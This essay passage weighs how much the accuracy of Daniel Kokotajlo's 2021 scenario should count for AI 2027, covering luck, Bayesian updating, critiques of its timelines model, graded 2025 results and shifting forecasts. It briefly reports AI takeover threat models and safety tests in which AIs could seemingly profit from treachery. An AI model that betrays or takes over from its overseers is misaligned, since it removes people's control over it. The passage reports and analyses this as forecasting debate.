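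Kokotajlo agreed that the post had been less startling to insiders, such as the acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic who had found it "about right". He guessed that two-thirds of the difference came from how much the reader had learned since 2021, and one-third from AI 2027 being more cautious because it had several authors, more scrutiny and less room for odd details. But he did not think this counted against him. In his experience, forecasters do unusually well by studying an important subject that others neglect and then making simple extrapolations.

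This is a fair defence of the 2021 post, but if people at the leading companies broadly shared Kokotajlo's expectations, the post's accuracy is evidence for their judgment as well as his. That may still help AI 2027, because some insiders expect very fast progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave a little weight to company researchers who expected AI to automate AI research even sooner than the three of them did.

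Kokotajlo went further in his interview with Collier, saying that "sensible moderates" had been wrong about AI for a decade, while Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had predicted in the 2000s that AGI would come in the late 2020s. He admitted that some people had been too bullish, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but thought they were a clear minority. He based this on his impression of the field rather than a count.

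### One success among many scenarios

Suppose 20 people each write a scenario, and each has a 5% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With three writers it is only 14%. So it matters how many people wrote comparable scenarios in 2021.

Very few other dated scenarios seem to have been as detailed as "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo's own Vignettes Workshop is a likely source of them, but the vignette that a reader posted under its announcement has no dates, and neither do Christiano's stories of AI disaster. The lack of rivals makes luck a weaker explanation for the scenario's success, although people also forget failed scenarios more easily than successful ones.

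Luck could also have played a part because the post's predictions depend on one another. Once Kokotajlo had predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents, several of his other predictions were likely to succeed or fail together. The 35 graded predictions are therefore much weaker evidence than 35 independent predictions would be. The best check on luck is a second scenario by the same person, and AI 2027 provides one.

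### From trends to an intelligence explosion

Kokotajlo himself gave the main reason for doubting that his success would carry over to AI 2027. He told the same reader that AI 2027 felt more speculative to him than the 2021 post had when he wrote it. The 2021 post followed fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities and its effects on society. AI 2027 follows such growth for about two years, and then the intelligence explosion starts. He would consider it a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 post did in 2025.

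Collier found parts of AI 2027's second half implausible, but the accuracy of the earlier post worried her. When she asked how much that should increase her confidence that Kokotajlo was generally right, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead, which makes forecasting easier, but covers more technological change. The 2021 post gets as far as agents. AI 2027 adds huge bureaucracies of agents, models that keep learning while in use, new model designs, and an intelligence explosion.

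Bayes' rule gives a way to think about the size of the update:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(good record | AI 2027 is right) / P(good record | AI 2027 is wrong)

Someone who gives AI 2027's central claim a 10% chance starts with odds of 1 to 9. If a good earlier record is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the record is equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 10%. A sceptic who expected useful chatbots and agents, followed by obstacles to faster research, would therefore have little reason to raise their estimate.

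Kokotajlo would reply that a world like the one in his 2026 chapter is a sign that something drastic is near. He may be right, but then the evidence is the state of AI in 2026, which anyone can examine without having heard of the 2021 post. The post adds only a reason to trust his judgment about what that state implies.

Kokotajlo and Collier also disagreed about the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo accepted that improbable claims need more evidence, but said people are often wrong about what is improbable. He suggested that readers imagine how strange the 2021 post would have sounded to them in 2021. He also criticised economists who rule out growth above 10% a year, arguing that growth rates have risen over the long run and that some living things reproduce within weeks. Collier replied that people at almost any moment in history would have been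 right to predict no Industrial Revolution in their lifetimes. The success of the 2021 post supports Kokotajlo insofar as it shows that sounding like science fiction is a poor reason to reject a forecast, but it doesn't refute Collier's point about how rare such transformations are.

### Critics of AI 2027's own evidence

Other criticisms concern AI 2027 itself and would apply even if the 2021 post had been entirely accurate. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Roose that the forecast did not "seem to be grounded in scientific evidence". Roose, not Farhadi, brings up the 2021 post in the column that The Star reprinted. Roose also doubted that superhuman coders would automatically gain the other skills needed for general intelligence.

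In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the scenario form. He cited the "Linda" experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which many people judged a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Extra detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, and this applies equally to the 2021 post.

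A computational physicist examined the model that AI 2027 used to forecast a superhuman coder. It relies partly on "time horizons", the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The model gave roughly 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together bring the total to only

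4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, however short it is at the start. The physicist found little justification for choosing this curve. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged several mistakes and offered a $500 reward for finding them, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The 2021 post cannot settle this dispute, because it used no such model and the new model's main estimates came from Lifland and another forecaster.

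Another critic thought AI 2027 reflected OpenAI's assumptions, especially in its picture of a single leading company that gains an overwhelming advantage from computing power and AI coders. The critic also thought that the amount by which better coding tools would speed up research was a guess, and that nobody could predict when a line of research would produce results. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 post before he joined OpenAI and had already drafted an AI takeover in 2027, so he did not get that particular idea from his employer, though this does not show whether the idea is correct.

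### How 2025 and 2026 turned out

Kokotajlo conceded more to Collier than most of his admirers had. He acknowledged that the wave of propaganda had not appeared, that the chip factories were late, and that the internet had not divided into political territories. He had expected technology companies to keep favouring the left in their moderation, and their opponents to build separate services. Instead, many companies became more neutral or moved towards Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, where plenty of left-wing users stayed. He remained unsure how much hidden AI propaganda there is, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

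He was also wrong about how developers would build agents. In the 2021 post, developers train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but real developers used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He expected assistants to play video games with their users, and overlooked how much computing this would take for little extra revenue. He predicted the product correctly but not the training that led to it, and this kind of error could matter more in AI 2027, where the danger comes from the goals that training gives the systems.

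He claimed two important successes for these years. Agents that can use a computer, browse the web and work for long periods arrived in 2025, and he called 2026 "the year of the AI assistant". Collier credited him with a third, less obvious success. In the 2021 post, he predicted that safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could seemingly profit from treachery, and that people would then argue over the confusing results. She said this had happened a lot in 2025. The prediction is unusually specific about how people would behave, which he generally predicted less well.

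In some respects, 2026 went beyond the story. Kokotajlo had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, and told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. More surprisingly, in October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A rival forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, had predicted that AI would produce no important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027 "except by accident".

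This weakens a reasonable objection to Kokotajlo's claim that the 2026 he imagined was close to an intelligence explosion, namely that the AI systems in it could not do original research. But mathematics differs from AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while an experiment on a new model may take weeks and a lot of computing power.

### AI 2027's own results

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of AI 2027's pace, based on its measurable predictions for 2025. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, after more data came in. The average over individual predictions was already 75% in February, but they preferred to average over categories. They considered most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

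| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Progress on coding time horizons was 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on AI 2027's published graph. That graph contained an error, and the physicist had already complained that it did not represent the model.

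AI 2027 placed its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. A one-year delay would compare well with the dates in the 2021 post. But a year matters more for AI 2027 because it calls for urgent action, as christyjestin had warned. The authors also graded themselves, though they published their measurements for others to check. And no grading of 2025 could test the intelligence explosion that the scenario places in 2027.

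### The authors' changing forecasts

Kokotajlo's median for advanced AI was 2028 when AI 2027 came out. He later moved his expectations back, which the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented as a delay to his "timeline for AI doom". During 2026 he and his colleagues moved their forecasts forward again. They used several different milestones, which are easy to confuse:

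- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
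|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but the forecast dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo then gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

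The November update changed much more. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level AI 2027 reaches five months later. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the team, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The team now puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

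AI 2027's authors became more confident in its dates mainly because of METR's report, after their own model had failed to predict the acceleration. Others reacted similarly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Anyone convinced by METR's evidence has a reason, independent of Kokotajlo's reputation, to take 2027 seriously.

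METR's evidence has the same gap as the 2021 record. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the evidence concerns the automation of AI research, not whether that automation will lead to superintelligence. For example, AI researchers might still lack data from other kinds of work. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments probably explained part of Anthropic's acceleration.

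Kokotajlo debated this step with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed about how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data. Each improvement would speed up the next, and years of progress might take months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

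Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected existing weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. For 2027, he predicted AI systems that could beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Their predictions should look very different by the end of 2027, but in November 2026 both men could accept every success of the 2021 post and still disagree.

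### From forecasts to advice

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) presents "Plan A", a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The paper describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo's record gives readers some reason to listen to his forecasts of what AI may soon be able to do, but much less reason to trust his judgment of which policies would work, because he did worst on politics in the 2021 post. One reader, Tóth Csaba, praised the plan's detail but objected that it assumes politicians will adopt the AI safety community's view by 2028 and leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies.
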